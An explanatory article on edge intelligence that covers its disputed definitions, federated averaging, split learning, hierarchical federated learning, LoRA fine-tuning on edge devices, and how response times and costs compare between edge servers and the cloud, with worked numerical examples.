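# Edge intelligence: how machine learning on edge servers differs from cloud training, and why it is prone to attack

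## What is edge intelligence?

Edge intelligence means running machine learning (software that learns a task from examples) close to where data originates. The software may run on phones, cameras, vehicles and sensors, or on small servers at base stations, factories and hospitals. The usual alternative is cloud computing, in which devices send their data over the internet to a distant data center and wait for the answer. The idea of bringing computers nearer to their users is older than the term. Companies were serving web pages from nearby machines in the 1990s, and in 2009 Microsoft built an edge prototype that recognized spoken commands from mobile phones, according to *Edge Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2019).

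### Cameras, an edge server and the cloud

A road intersection might have a camera on each corner, each with a small computer that detects cars and pedestrians. These cameras are the devices. The edge server is a computer a few hundred meters away, at the foot of a mobile base station. It has a handful of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning) and works for all the cameras in the area. The cloud is a data center much farther away, perhaps in another country, with thousands of GPUs.

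ETSI (2024), the European standards body for telecommunications, describes much the same arrangement in its requirements for edge computing. An application close to the radio network takes in a very large amount of video and sensor data, extracts the important part and sends only that to a central server. ETSI's examples include spotting abandoned luggage and monitoring car parks. ETSI allows the edge server to be at the mast, at a point where several cells' traffic comes together, at the edge of the operator's core network, or inside a moving passenger vehicle. Edge servers range from a computer no bigger than a credit card to several racks of servers, and Zhou and colleagues treat physical closeness to the source of the data as the most important feature.

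Privacy and data volume are two common reasons not to send the video to the cloud. Street cameras record identifiable people, and privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR favor processing that footage locally. A single high-resolution security camera can produce up to 56 megabits per second, or roughly 600 gigabytes a day, according to *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It is still unclear how much of this computing will be done at base stations. In September 2026 the French operator Orange was preparing to test Nokia's AI-RAN platform, which combines radio equipment with AI computing, in its live network. Orange was also exploring whether the same computers could do other AI work, according to *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026).

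### Models, training and inference

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a video frame, into an output, such as the label "truck". Its behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. AlexNet, the image classifier that won a well-known recognition contest in 2012, has about 61 million of them.

Training is the search for good values. The parameters usually start out random. The computer feeds in an example with a known answer, compares the model's output with that answer, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Every parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

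$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a model with one parameter might predict the number of waiting cars as $w$ times the number of lanes. With $w = 1$ and two lanes, it predicts 2 cars, but there are 6. The squared-error loss is 16, and the gradient is $2 \times (2 - 6) \times 2 = -16$. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step raises $w$ to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6, which reduces the loss to 5.76. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, updating millions of parameters each time.

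Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs. The data passes through the model once to produce an answer, without computing a loss or changing any parameters, so inference takes much less computation than training. For edge video systems that retrain as they run, Ryu and colleagues cite a computational load 3.3 to 9 times that of inference alone, including the labeling of new examples and the trial runs to find good settings. Operators typically give an edge server enough hardware for inference, which leaves little capacity for training.

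Training at the edge is useful at the intersection because conditions there change. A small model trained on dry, sunny footage starts missing pedestrians at dusk or in the rain, a problem engineers call data drift. *ECCO* (He, Kossmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how an edge server corrects this. When the camera detects that its scene has changed, it requests retraining and begins sending sample frames. The server uses a large, accurate model to label those frames, trains the small model on the result, and sends the new version back to the camera.

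Earlier systems did this separately for every camera. ECCO groups cameras whose scenes are changing in similar ways, typically because they are near one another, and trains one shared model for the group. In a test by He and colleagues on video from three drones flying in formation, one GPU training a shared model did about as well as three GPUs training separate ones. Sharing a model also matters for security, because each camera's model now depends on footage from the other cameras. ECCO's cameras send raw frames to the server, whereas in federated learning each device keeps its footage and sends only the changes it would make to the model.

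### The dispute over the definition

Researchers have never agreed on what the term "edge intelligence" covers. In September 2019, Deng, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Edge Intelligence* that no formal, internationally acknowledged definition existed. In *Clustered Edge Intelligence*, Donta (2026) still distinguished three meanings in use or proposed.

Edge intelligence can also mean AI that manages the edge itself. A roadside computer might predict that it is about to overheat and lower its frame rate in time, or a traffic pole might divide scarce bandwidth among its cameras. Deng and colleagues call this "AI for edge" and distinguish it from "AI on edge", which means training and running models at the edge. Donta proposes that the term refer to conclusions that devices draw and could share with one another, such as that a bus is late or a road is congested. Most security research concerns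 AI on edge.

Definitions of AI on edge differ mainly in which hardware they include. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) defines edge AI narrowly, as AI that runs on the local device that collected the data rather than in the cloud. Its definition includes TinyML, which is machine learning on chips that draw very little power. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, defines edge inference slightly more broadly, allowing the model to run on a device or an edge server as long as it produces its results without contacting the cloud.

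Zhou and colleagues reported that most organizations and journalists held the narrow view in 2019. They objected to it for three reasons. First, running a large model entirely on a device requires an expensive processor, which rules out the many cheap or old devices already installed. Second, splitting the work between edge and cloud can be faster and use less energy than doing everything locally, so the narrow view excludes some of the best designs. Third, people who think only of inference tend to assume that training happens in the cloud, which requires sending all the training data there. They therefore count as edge intelligence any arrangement that uses the data and computing power of devices, edge servers and the cloud together to train or run a model well.

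This wide definition excludes very little. Even a phone app that does a little processing before passing the rest to a data center would qualify. But the choice of definition determines which attacks are considered. Oesch and colleagues worry chiefly about someone stealing a device and extracting its model, which the narrow definition covers. Only the wide definition includes an edge server that builds a shared model from hundreds of devices, where a malicious device can do harm without any theft.

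The definition in *Edge Intelligence* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020), the third survey of that name, has a different problem. It reasonably describes connected systems that collect, store, process and analyze data near its source, but it adds that the purpose is partly to protect the privacy and security of the data. Whether edge systems do protect it is a factual question that a definition should not settle in advance.

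### Six levels

Zhou and colleagues define edge intelligence broadly, so they rate systems on six levels, starting from a baseline in which the cloud does everything.

| Level | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Cloud | Cloud |
| 1 | Cloud | Cloud and edge together |
| 2 | Cloud | Within the edge, with help from edge servers or nearby devices |
| 3 | Cloud | On the device alone |
| 4 | Cloud and edge together | Cloud and edge together |
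| 5 | Within the edge | Within the edge |
| 6 | On the device alone | On the device alone |

The levels are ordered by how much data leaves the device and how far it goes. At Level 1, the intersection's edge server might handle the easy frames and forward the hard ones to the cloud. At Level 2, no frame goes further than the base station, and at Level 3, none leaves the camera. In both cases, the model is still trained in a data center. From Level 4 upward, the edge also takes part in training.

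According to Zhou and colleagues, the best level on the scale depends on the application. As the level rises, data spends less time in transit, less of it is exposed on the way, and long-distance bandwidth costs fall. But weaker machines do the computing, which takes longer and uses more energy. A battery-powered sensor that reports once an hour has little reason to train its own model, whereas a hospital that may not export its scans would benefit from training on site.

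The argument seems right, but "privacy" on this scale means only that raw data travels less. A system's level does not show who could tamper with its model. The scale also omits a drawback of Level 6. A camera that trains entirely alone learns only from what it has seen itself, so it will be unprepared for its first snowfall even if every other camera in town has seen snow.

Edge servers take part in training at Levels 4 and 5. Zhou and colleagues describe a hybrid design that covers both levels, with edge servers as the hub. The servers either train together with the cloud or exchange model updates among themselves. ECCO is closest to Level 5 because its edge server does the retraining and its cameras run inference. Federated learning belongs at Level 4 when edge servers sit between the devices and the cloud.

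Not every edge system needs to reach that level. Ryu and colleagues took a compact vision model with 21 million parameters, which its developers had pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, and ran it on driving footage without retraining, effectively at Level 2. It identified 88.8 percent of objects correctly, beating four systems that retrain continuously by up to 16 percent while using 47 to 89 percent less GPU time. The result seriously challenges the assumption behind systems like ECCO. However, it doesn't fully isolate the effect of retraining, because the four rival systems used ResNet18, an older and weaker network, so some of the advantage must come from the better model. The pretrained model also did badly on uncommon objects, mistaking 41 percent of trucks for cars. The case for training at the edge is probably strongest where the data is unusual or may not be moved.

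### Cloud and edge training compared

When training does move to the edge, more changes than its location. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compares training in a data center with two kinds of federated learning: one in which a few organizations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together, and one in which a very large number of phones or sensors do. The table follows that comparison, except for the row on control, which is based on who owns the machines.

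| | Cloud data center | Edge: a few organizations | Edge: many devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | One operator, in one place | Each organization holds its own | Each device holds its own |
| Who controls the machines | The same operator | Each organization | The devices' many owners |
| Participants | 1 to 1,000 computing nodes | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| How alike their data is | As alike as the operator likes, by shuffling | Different at each site | Different on each device |
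| Links and availability | Very fast internal network, nodes almost always on | Long-distance links, participants almost always on | Wi-Fi or slower; 5 percent or more drop out during a round |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and an edge server at a base station often falls between the last two columns. For example, it may serve a few hundred cameras that belong to one city and rarely go offline. The first row doesn't apply to ECCO, because its cameras send their frames to the server.

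Data is less alike across edge devices than across the computers in a data center. In a data center, an engineer can pool all the examples, shuffle them and split them so that each computer gets a fair sample of the whole. At the edge, each device has only the data its surroundings supply. In the four collections of driving footage that Ryu and colleagues used, cars made up 52 to 78 percent of the objects and people 12 to 35 percent. A camera outside a school and a camera on a freeway would differ far more. Statisticians call such data non-IID, meaning that the examples on different devices do not come independently from one common distribution. Non-IID data makes training harder and can make an honest device look abnormal compared with its neighbors.

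Control of the machines is even more divided than the table suggests. ETSI's requirements allow for edge platforms on computers that a third party owns and operates, so the camera, the edge server and the cloud service may be run by three different companies.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually classify harm to a computer system by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the information. At the intersection, that information includes the footage and the model's parameters, which may have been expensive to produce. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data, the model or the results, so that the model still identifies a truck as a truck. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

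NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in nearly the same way, except that researchers in this area tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality". Attacks can happen during or after training. An attacker who corrupts enough of the training data makes the finished model useless to everyone, and NIST counts this as an attack on availability even though every server is still running.

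The goals can fail separately. Oesch and colleagues point out that keeping a model's parameters perfectly secret does not stop a doctored image from fooling the model. Keeping data local, often cited as a reason the edge is more secure, helps protect confidentiality, but by itself it does not prevent a participant from corrupting a shared model or an edge server from going down. It does not guarantee confidentiality either. The security-camera company Verkada sold cameras that ran their AI at the edge, but it neglected strong passwords, encryption of customer data and proper network controls. In 2021 hackers gained access to 150,000 of its customers' live cameras, along with audio recordings and Wi-Fi credentials.

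## How does an edge server build one model from many devices?

An edge server can train a model on its devices' data in three ways. The devices can send the server their raw data, changes they have made to a shared model, or intermediate results from running part of the model on their data. The choice determines how much traffic the network carries and how much computing each device does.

### Raw-data pooling, federated learning and split learning

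In raw-data pooling, devices upload their examples and the server trains on them together, as a data center would. ECCO, the retraining system for street cameras, works this way. *An Introduction to Communication Efficient Edge Machine Learning* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) recommends pooling for closed networks in factories, companies and homes because it considers privacy not to be an issue there, though that seems doubtful for homes. Devices send each example only once, and the server can save bandwidth by requesting only the most useful examples, such as those for which the current model's predictions are uncertain.

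Federated learning keeps the training examples on the devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The server sends each participating device a copy of the model. Each device trains its copy on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into one new model, a step called aggregation. This cycle is called a round, and training usually takes hundreds of rounds.

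Split learning divides the model between the device and the server. A neural network consists of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure in which a device runs the first layers, up to a "cut layer", and sends that layer's output to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and works backward through its layers. It then sends the gradient at the cut layer back to the device, which uses it to adjust the first layers.

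The server in split learning never receives the original image, but in the basic version it does receive the label, which it uses to compute the loss. In a hospital, the label may be the diagnosis. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore also propose a U-shaped version, in which the device runs the last layers and keeps the label. During training, the layer's output passes through the cut, although the survey *Training Machine Learning models at the Edge* (Khouas, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) describes the exchange as one of layer weights.

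In the sequential form of split learning, devices train one at a time, and each sends the parameters of its front part of the model to the next (*Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, 2023). The time for one pass therefore grows with the number of devices. *SplitFed* (2020) avoids this wait by having the server train with all devices in parallel while a second server averages their front parts, as in federated learning.

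| | Raw-data pooling | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the device | Training examples | Updates | Cut-layer outputs, usually with labels |
| What comes back | The trained model | A new shared model every round | Gradients at the cut layer |
| Who does the training | The server | The devices | Devices and server together |
| What drives the traffic | Amount of data | Size of the model and number of rounds | Amount of data and number of passes over it |

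Split learning requires much less computation on each device than federated learning does. Vepakomma and colleagues compared the methods on an image-recognition task with 100 devices, and federated learning required 29.4 teraflops of computation from each device while split learning required 0.15. They compared network traffic on a different model, and the result depended on the number of devices. With 100 devices, federated learning used less traffic, at 3 gigabytes per device compared with 6 for split learning. With 500 devices, split learning used less, at 1.2 gigabytes per device compared with 2.4 for federated learning.

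In split learning, a device sends intermediate values for every example it holds. Spreading the same data over five times as many devices leaves each with a fifth of the examples, and so a fifth of the traffic. In federated learning, each device sends an update the size of the whole model, however little data it has. Split learning therefore suits weak devices that hold little data when the model is big. With either method, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct examples from the updates or intermediate values.

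### Federated averaging step by step

Most federated systems still combine updates by federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues published with the idea. A round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current parameters, $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues mostly used a tenth of the devices, because adding more brought diminishing returns.
2. Each chosen device $k$ starts from $w_t$ and takes a number of gradient steps on its own $n_k$ examples, often going through them several times.
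3. The device sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the server. Sending the difference from $w_t$ has the same effect.
4. The server averages the results, giving each device a weight proportional to its number of examples.

In symbols, with $n$ as the total number of examples on the participating devices:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^k$$

The one-parameter model from the previous section, which predicts the number of waiting cars as $w$ times the number of lanes, shows how the weights work. Suppose three cameras all start the round at $w = 1$:

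| Camera | Examples | Weight | $w$ after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

The new shared model has $w = 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.7$. A plain average would have given 3.67, because camera C would have counted as much as camera A even though it recorded a sixth as much traffic.

If every device took one gradient step on all its data, this procedure would be identical to ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data and would need many rounds. McMahan and colleagues were designing for phones that could upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, so they let each device do more computing between uploads. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled and divided among 100 simulated devices. Reaching 99 percent accuracy took 626 rounds with one step per round,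 but only 20 when each device made five passes over its data in small batches. On a more realistic task, predicting the next word in posts by more than 500,000 authors, the number of rounds fell from 820 to 35.

Averaging the parameters of two networks may produce a useless model, even when both networks do the same job, because their parameters can be arranged quite differently. McMahan and colleagues saw this when they averaged two digit recognizers trained from different random starting points. When both began from the same starting point, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending out one common model.

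### How non-IID data pulls local models apart

Devices that start from the same model soon diverge in training if their data differs. Suppose the model estimates the number of waiting cars as $w$ times the number of lanes. Camera A watches a one-lane road where 1 car is waiting, and camera B watches a three-lane road where 9 are. Camera A's loss, $(w-1)^2$, is lowest at $w = 1$, and camera B's, $(3w-9)^2$, is lowest at $w = 3$. If each camera trains until it fits its own road and both have equally many examples, the server's average is 2. Their combined loss is lowest at 2.8, because the same error in $w$ raises the loss more on the wider road. More rounds would not help, because the cameras would return to 1 and 3 every time.

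Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this effect client drift. They proved that it slows federated averaging even when every device takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly. Shorter local training reduces the drift. With a single step per round, the two cameras would approach 2.8, but the algorithm would no longer reduce communication, which is the reason for using it.

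In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy is lost when devices hold different classes of data. They used ten devices and three datasets, which were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and recordings of spoken keywords. When each device held only one class, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on the digits, 51 on the photographs and 55 on the keywords, compared with training on pooled data. With two classes per device, the losses fell to about 2, 16 and 15 points.

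Zhao and colleagues then varied the skew more finely. For each device, they took the difference between its share of every class and that class's share of all the data, and added up the absolute differences. With ten equally common classes, a device that holds only one class scores 1.8, because its share of that class is 0.9 too high and its share of each of the other nine is 0.1 too low. On CIFAR-10, moderate skew lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81 percent at a score of 0 to 78 percent at 1.08, but extreme skew lowered it to 54 percent at 1.76 and 44 percent at 1.8.

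That is fairly encouraging for systems that use street cameras, since nearly all of the cameras record some cars and some pedestrians. But the score is based only on classes. Two cameras may record the same mix of road users and still have very different data because one of them faces the low sun every evening.

McMahan and colleagues had described federated averaging as robust to non-IID data, which seems to conflict with a loss of 51 points. Their evidence came from easier cases, and they tested CIFAR-10 only with shuffled data. On the digits, with two classes per device, the algorithm still reached 99 percent accuracy, although some settings needed more rounds than the one-step method. On a text-prediction task in which each role in Shakespeare's plays was one device, it learned faster from the uneven data than from a shuffled version, perhaps because a few roles have very many lines.

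Zhao and colleagues suggest giving every device the same small set of examples from all classes. On CIFAR-10, sharing a set equal to 5 percent of the data raised accuracy by about 30 points in the extreme case. The operator must have such examples and be free to distribute them, which is easier with pictures of trucks than with medical scans.

SCAFFOLD, the algorithm that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, corrects the local steps instead. Each device keeps an estimate $c_i$ of the direction in which its own data pulls the model, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, $c$. A local step then becomes

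$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\bigl(g_i(w) - c_i + c\bigr)$$

where $g_i(w)$ is the device's gradient. The correction subtracts the device's own pull and adds everyone's, so that local training heads roughly where pooled training would. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this converges however different the devices' data is. In exchange, each device must send a second set of numbers as large as the model and remember its estimate from one round to the next. That is reasonable for a fixed group of cameras, less so for phones that may join once and never return.

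### Hierarchical federated averaging

The aggregating server's location also affects training speed and accuracy. A server at a base station exchanges models with its devices quickly, but it reaches only the devices in its area. A cloud server can reach millions of devices, but over slower and less predictable connections. *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as the central trade-off. Training with one edge server is fast, but the model is less accurate because it learns from too few devices. The paper's test on CIFAR-10 showed a clear accuracy gap.

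HierFAVG uses both edge servers and a cloud server. Each device takes $\kappa_1$ local training steps, then its edge server averages the models from its devices and sends them the result. After $\kappa_2$ of these edge aggregations, the cloud averages the edge servers' models and sends the new model to every device. Both averages give more weight to models trained on more data. For example, with $\kappa_1 = 6$ and $\kappa_2 = 10$, a device synchronizes with the other devices on its edge server every 6 steps and with the whole system every 60. When $\kappa_2 = 1$, HierFAVG is the same as ordinary federated averaging through the cloud.

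Liu and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much the resulting model can differ from one trained on pooled data. The limit has one part for differences among the devices under an edge server and another for differences between edge servers. Frequent edge aggregation keeps the models on one server's devices similar, but only the cloud can correct differences between servers. So the cloud can aggregate less often if each edge server's devices, taken together, resemble the whole population.

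A simulation tested this with 50 devices, 5 edge servers and a cloud server, with ten devices per edge server. For MNIST, each device held images of a single digit. In the "edge-IID" case, the ten devices at each edge server covered all ten digits, so the servers had similar data. In the "edge-NIID" case, the devices at each server covered only five digits. For CIFAR-10, each device held two classes of images and was assigned to an edge server at random.

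| Task and target accuracy | $\kappa_1$ | $\kappa_2$ | Training time (seconds) | Energy used by devices (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data at each edge server, 85% | 60 | 1 | 385.9 | 29.4 |
| | 6 | 10 | 97.7 | 19 |
| MNIST, different data at each edge server, 85% | 60 | 1 | 405.5 | 30.8 |
| | 6 | 10 | 148.4 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 50 | 1 | 109,800 | 7,117.5 |
| | 25 | 2 | 75,760 | 6,731 |
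| | 5 | 10 | 49,350 | 13,135 |

The cloud aggregates at a fixed interval of 60 or 50 local steps, depending on the task, and only the number of edge aggregations in between changes. On MNIST, using ten edge aggregations instead of one cut training time by three quarters when the servers had similar data, and by less when their data differed. Data on real edge servers probably differs too, because each server serves a particular place.

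On CIFAR-10 the time fell by more than half, but the devices used nearly twice as much energy. In the simulation, a device uses 0.4 joules for a local step and 16.5 to upload the 5.9-million-parameter model. Fifty steps with one upload therefore take 36.5 joules, and fifty steps with ten uploads take 185. The totals in the table correspond to 195 cloud aggregations in the first case and 71 in the second. Frequent edge averaging reduced the number of cloud aggregations needed, but not by enough to offset the energy used by the extra uploads. The middle setting, with two edge aggregations, was faster than using the cloud alone and used slightly less energy.

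The figure of 49,350 seconds may be a mistake. The same settings (4 seconds per step and 33 seconds per upload to the edge) reproduce the other CIFAR-10 times in the table to within 0.1 percent, but here they give about 61,000 seconds. Counting only five of the ten uploads would give the published figure. Even 61,000 seconds would be 44 percent less than the time needed to train through the cloud alone.

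A larger reservation is that Liu and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that communicating with the cloud takes ten times as long as communicating with the edge server. *FedOC* (2025) also treats the cloud link as much slower, but *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Social Network with Mobility* (2025) calls the delay between edge server and cloud negligible. If that delay were zero in the CIFAR-10 simulation, the two times would be about 45,000 and 38,000 seconds, so hierarchy would still save time, but only about a sixth.

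Vadnere, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the delays in *EdgeFaaS*, using 100 small Raspberry Pi computers, five edge servers in five locations, and Amazon's cloud. A short message took 0.02 to 0.09 seconds to travel from a device to an edge server and back, and 0.16 to 0.21 seconds to the cloud and back. The round trip to the cloud took two to eight times as long, depending on the location. The time to upload a whole model also depends on bandwidth, so the ratio for training may differ.

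Their federated learning test also shows that hierarchy can reduce accuracy. With all 100 devices reporting directly to the cloud, a digit recognizer reached 84.74 percent accuracy. With ten groups of ten devices, training was faster, but accuracy was only 70.96 percent. Vadnere and colleagues attribute this to the small groups, and accuracy did fall as the groups shrank. But the cloud aggregated 25 times in the direct version and only 5 times in every hierarchical one, which probably explains part of the loss. Both results are poor for MNIST, where McMahan and colleagues reached 99 percent, so better-tuned training might narrow the gap.

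FedOC relies less on the cloud by using devices in range of two edge servers, which can carry model information from one server to the other. In simulations, moderately reducing how often the cloud aggregated models sped up training, and models still spread between servers when the cloud took no part.

### Fine-tuning language models at the edge

Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 concerns large language models, the kind behind chatbots. They are far too large to train from scratch on a phone, so researchers take a model that is already trained and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on local data such as a clinic's vocabulary or a user's way of writing. Even then, sending billions of parameters to a server every round would be impractical.

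The usual answer is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the devices train while the original model stays fixed. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a large matrix of parameters $W$ inside the model. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*FLoRIST* (2025) gives the example of a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million parameters. With a LoRA rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. The devices and the server exchange only these two smaller matrices, which together contain 262,144 parameters, or 0.4 percent of the original number.

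Adapters greatly reduce traffic, but they can lower accuracy. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) reports a test on an image model in which adapters reduced the data communicated from 2.56 gigabytes to 7.02 megabytes. Accuracy was 88.05 percent, compared with 92.09 percent when the devices trained the full model.

In 2024 Khouas and colleagues still called federated training of large language models experimental. Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeFlowerTune*, have since run it on real hardware: four models of Android phone and a small Nvidia computer, connected over Wi-Fi to a server with two GPUs. One of their tasks, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a short text. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters and obtained these results:

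| Training method | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.21% |
| Each device alone | 71.99% |
| Split learning with LoRA | 76.79% |
| Federated averaging with LoRA | 77.68% |
| Pooled data | 80.24% |

Collaboration clearly helped, but keeping the data on the devices lowered the results by 2.6 points compared with pooling it. Geng and colleagues divided a public dataset into portions of about equal size instead of using the device owners' own data, which made federated learning easier than it would be in real life. The models were also small, with at most a billion parameters, because typical edge devices cannot fine-tune larger ones. The researchers had to exclude iPhones because their operating system shuts down background programs that use a lot of memory.

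The method of combining the adapters has changed little in ten years. In *CARE-FL*, a November 2026 design for models that handle several kinds of input, the server still uses federated averaging, applied separately to the $A$ and $B$ matrices. This is slightly wrong mathematically, because each device's change to the model is the product $BA$. If one device has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ and another has $B = 3$ and $A = 3$, their changes are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging the factors first gives $2 \times 2 = 4$.

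*Cloud-Edge LLM Collaborative Learning via Accelerating Personalized Bilevel Optimization* (2026) lists several solutions to this problem. FLoRA stacks the devices' matrices instead of averaging them, while FFA-LoRA fixes $A$ at its random starting values and trains only $B$. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, counted the bytes each approach sends and found that training both matrices at first, then freezing one when progress slows, is a good compromise. This sent 40.5 percent less data than FLoRA, with almost no loss of quality.

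Even with adapters, a phone or a fanless computer heats up during training and slows its processor to cool down. The server normally waits for all the updates before it aggregates them, so one hot device can delay the whole round. *Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) lets each device train fewer adapter layers and send a smaller part of its update as it heats up. This kept temperatures stable on the test devices.

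Federated learning is well established in phone keyboards, where, as Shrestha and colleagues note, it has improved language models on a large scale without collecting what people type. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) describes a deployment between sites on different continents, where the slowest participant likewise limits the speed of training. Public evidence for the three-level arrangement, in which edge servers aggregate updates between the devices and the cloud, still comes mostly from simulations and test systems such as the one Vadnere and colleagues built.

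## How much time and money does the edge save?

The time an edge server saves in training depends on how slow the cloud link is, as the simulations of hierarchical averaging showed. The same is true of inference, where a person or machine waits for each answer, but those savings are easier to measure because every request has a clear start and finish.

### The parts of response time

A request to a server takes time in four ways. The device uploads its data, signals travel to the server and back, the request waits its turn, and the server runs the model. The response time $T$ is the sum:

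$$T = \frac{D}{B} + n + w + s$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data, $B$ the upload speed, $n$ the network round trip, $w$ the waiting time and $s$ the computing time. *The Hidden Cost of the Edge* (Ali-Eldin, Wang and Shenoy, 2021) uses $n$, $w$ and $s$. The upload term matters for images and video, but the answer sent back is usually small enough to ignore. *To Offload or Not To Offload* (2025) used a similar method, combining measured computing times with queuing theory, and its predictions differed from real response times by 2.2 percent on average.

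As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a camera sends an 8-megabit image over a link that carries 50 megabits per second. The upload takes 160 ms whether the server is nearby or far away, because the camera's own link is the bottleneck. The edge server is 10 ms away and needs 60 ms to run the model, for a total of 230 ms. The cloud is 40 ms away but has faster chips that need only 15 ms, for a total of 215 ms. The cloud wins, and small changes to the figures can reverse the result:

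| Change to the example | Edge (ms) | Cloud (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 215 |
| Cloud round trip is 80 ms | 230 | 255 |
| Edge server has the same chips as the cloud | 185 | 215 |
| Same chips, but requests wait 40 ms at the edge | 225 | 215 |
| Camera compresses the image to 0.8 megabits | 86 | 71 |
| Congestion on the way to the cloud cuts the upload to 20 megabits per second | 230 | 455 |

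The edge is faster when it saves more round-trip time than it adds in waiting and computing. Compressing the image helps the edge and the cloud equally, and here it saves far more time than choosing the better server does.

Distance matters somewhat more for large files than the formula implies, because an internet connection speeds up only as the receiver confirms that data has arrived. In *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) added a slightly varying delay of about 5 ms in each direction to a test network, which increased the time to upload 2.3 megabytes from 175 ms to 271 ms.

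### How close the cloud already is

Edge computing took shape around 2009, when cloud companies had few data centers and most users were far from them. In *Pruning Edge Research with Latency Shears* (2020), Mohan, Corneo and colleagues checked whether this was still true. They had more than 3,200 small measuring devices in 166 countries contact 101 data centers every three hours for nine months. About 80 percent of the devices in Europe and North America reached a data center within 20 ms on their fastest attempt. In all but 16 countries, the fastest device took less than 100 ms, roughly the point at which people start to notice a delay.

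*Surrounded by the Clouds* (Corneo, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a larger study of 189 data centers, found 45 countries with a best time below 10 ms. But best times understate the usual delay. In a shorter article of the same name, Corneo counted only 24 countries that met a 20 ms limit at least three quarters of the time, although 140 reliably met 100 ms.

The cloud has spread further since both studies were published. Amazon had 22 data center locations when Mohan and colleagues wrote. By 2025 it had 36 cloud regions and 34 smaller sites near cities, according to *Navigating the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2025).

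*Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction* (Sharma, Akselsen and colleagues, 2026) compares the cloud with a real edge server close to the core of Telenor's 5G network in Norway. A simulated power-line sensor sent a few readings, and a small neural network returned a predicted cable temperature. There was so little to upload or compute that the response time was almost entirely network delay.

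| Server | Average response (ms) | Cost of a small server process for a year (Norwegian kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Telenor edge server | 44.6 | No published price |
| Microsoft cloud, eastern Norway | 47.7 | 4,909 |
| Microsoft cloud, western Norway | 48.8 | 6,231 |
| Microsoft cloud, Sweden | 78.5 | 4,292 |

The edge server saved 34 ms compared with the cloud in Sweden but only 3 ms compared with the nearest cloud. Most of the remaining 45 ms probably came from the mobile network itself. At a remote site with a weak 4G signal, all three cloud locations took about 660 ms, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. A server at the foot of the mast might do better than one near the network's core, but the data would still have to cross the radio link.

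Mobile networks have had longer delays than their specifications suggest. *A Survey on Cloud-Based 6G Deployments* (2026) cites measurements of two American 5G networks in which the best radio delay was 0.85 ms, but this was achieved only about 2 percent of the time. Ookla, the company behind the Speedtest app, reports in *Beyond Download Speed* (2026) that typical delays were below 50 ms in 18 of 22 national markets and below 10 ms in none.

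Congestion affects delay more than distance does. In late 2025 the typical delay on American mobile networks was 51 ms, but it rose to 683 ms when a download used all of a connection's capacity, according to Fierce Network's *A reality check on AI latency*. Data must cross the same radio link to reach an edge server, so using one does little to shorten a queue on that link.

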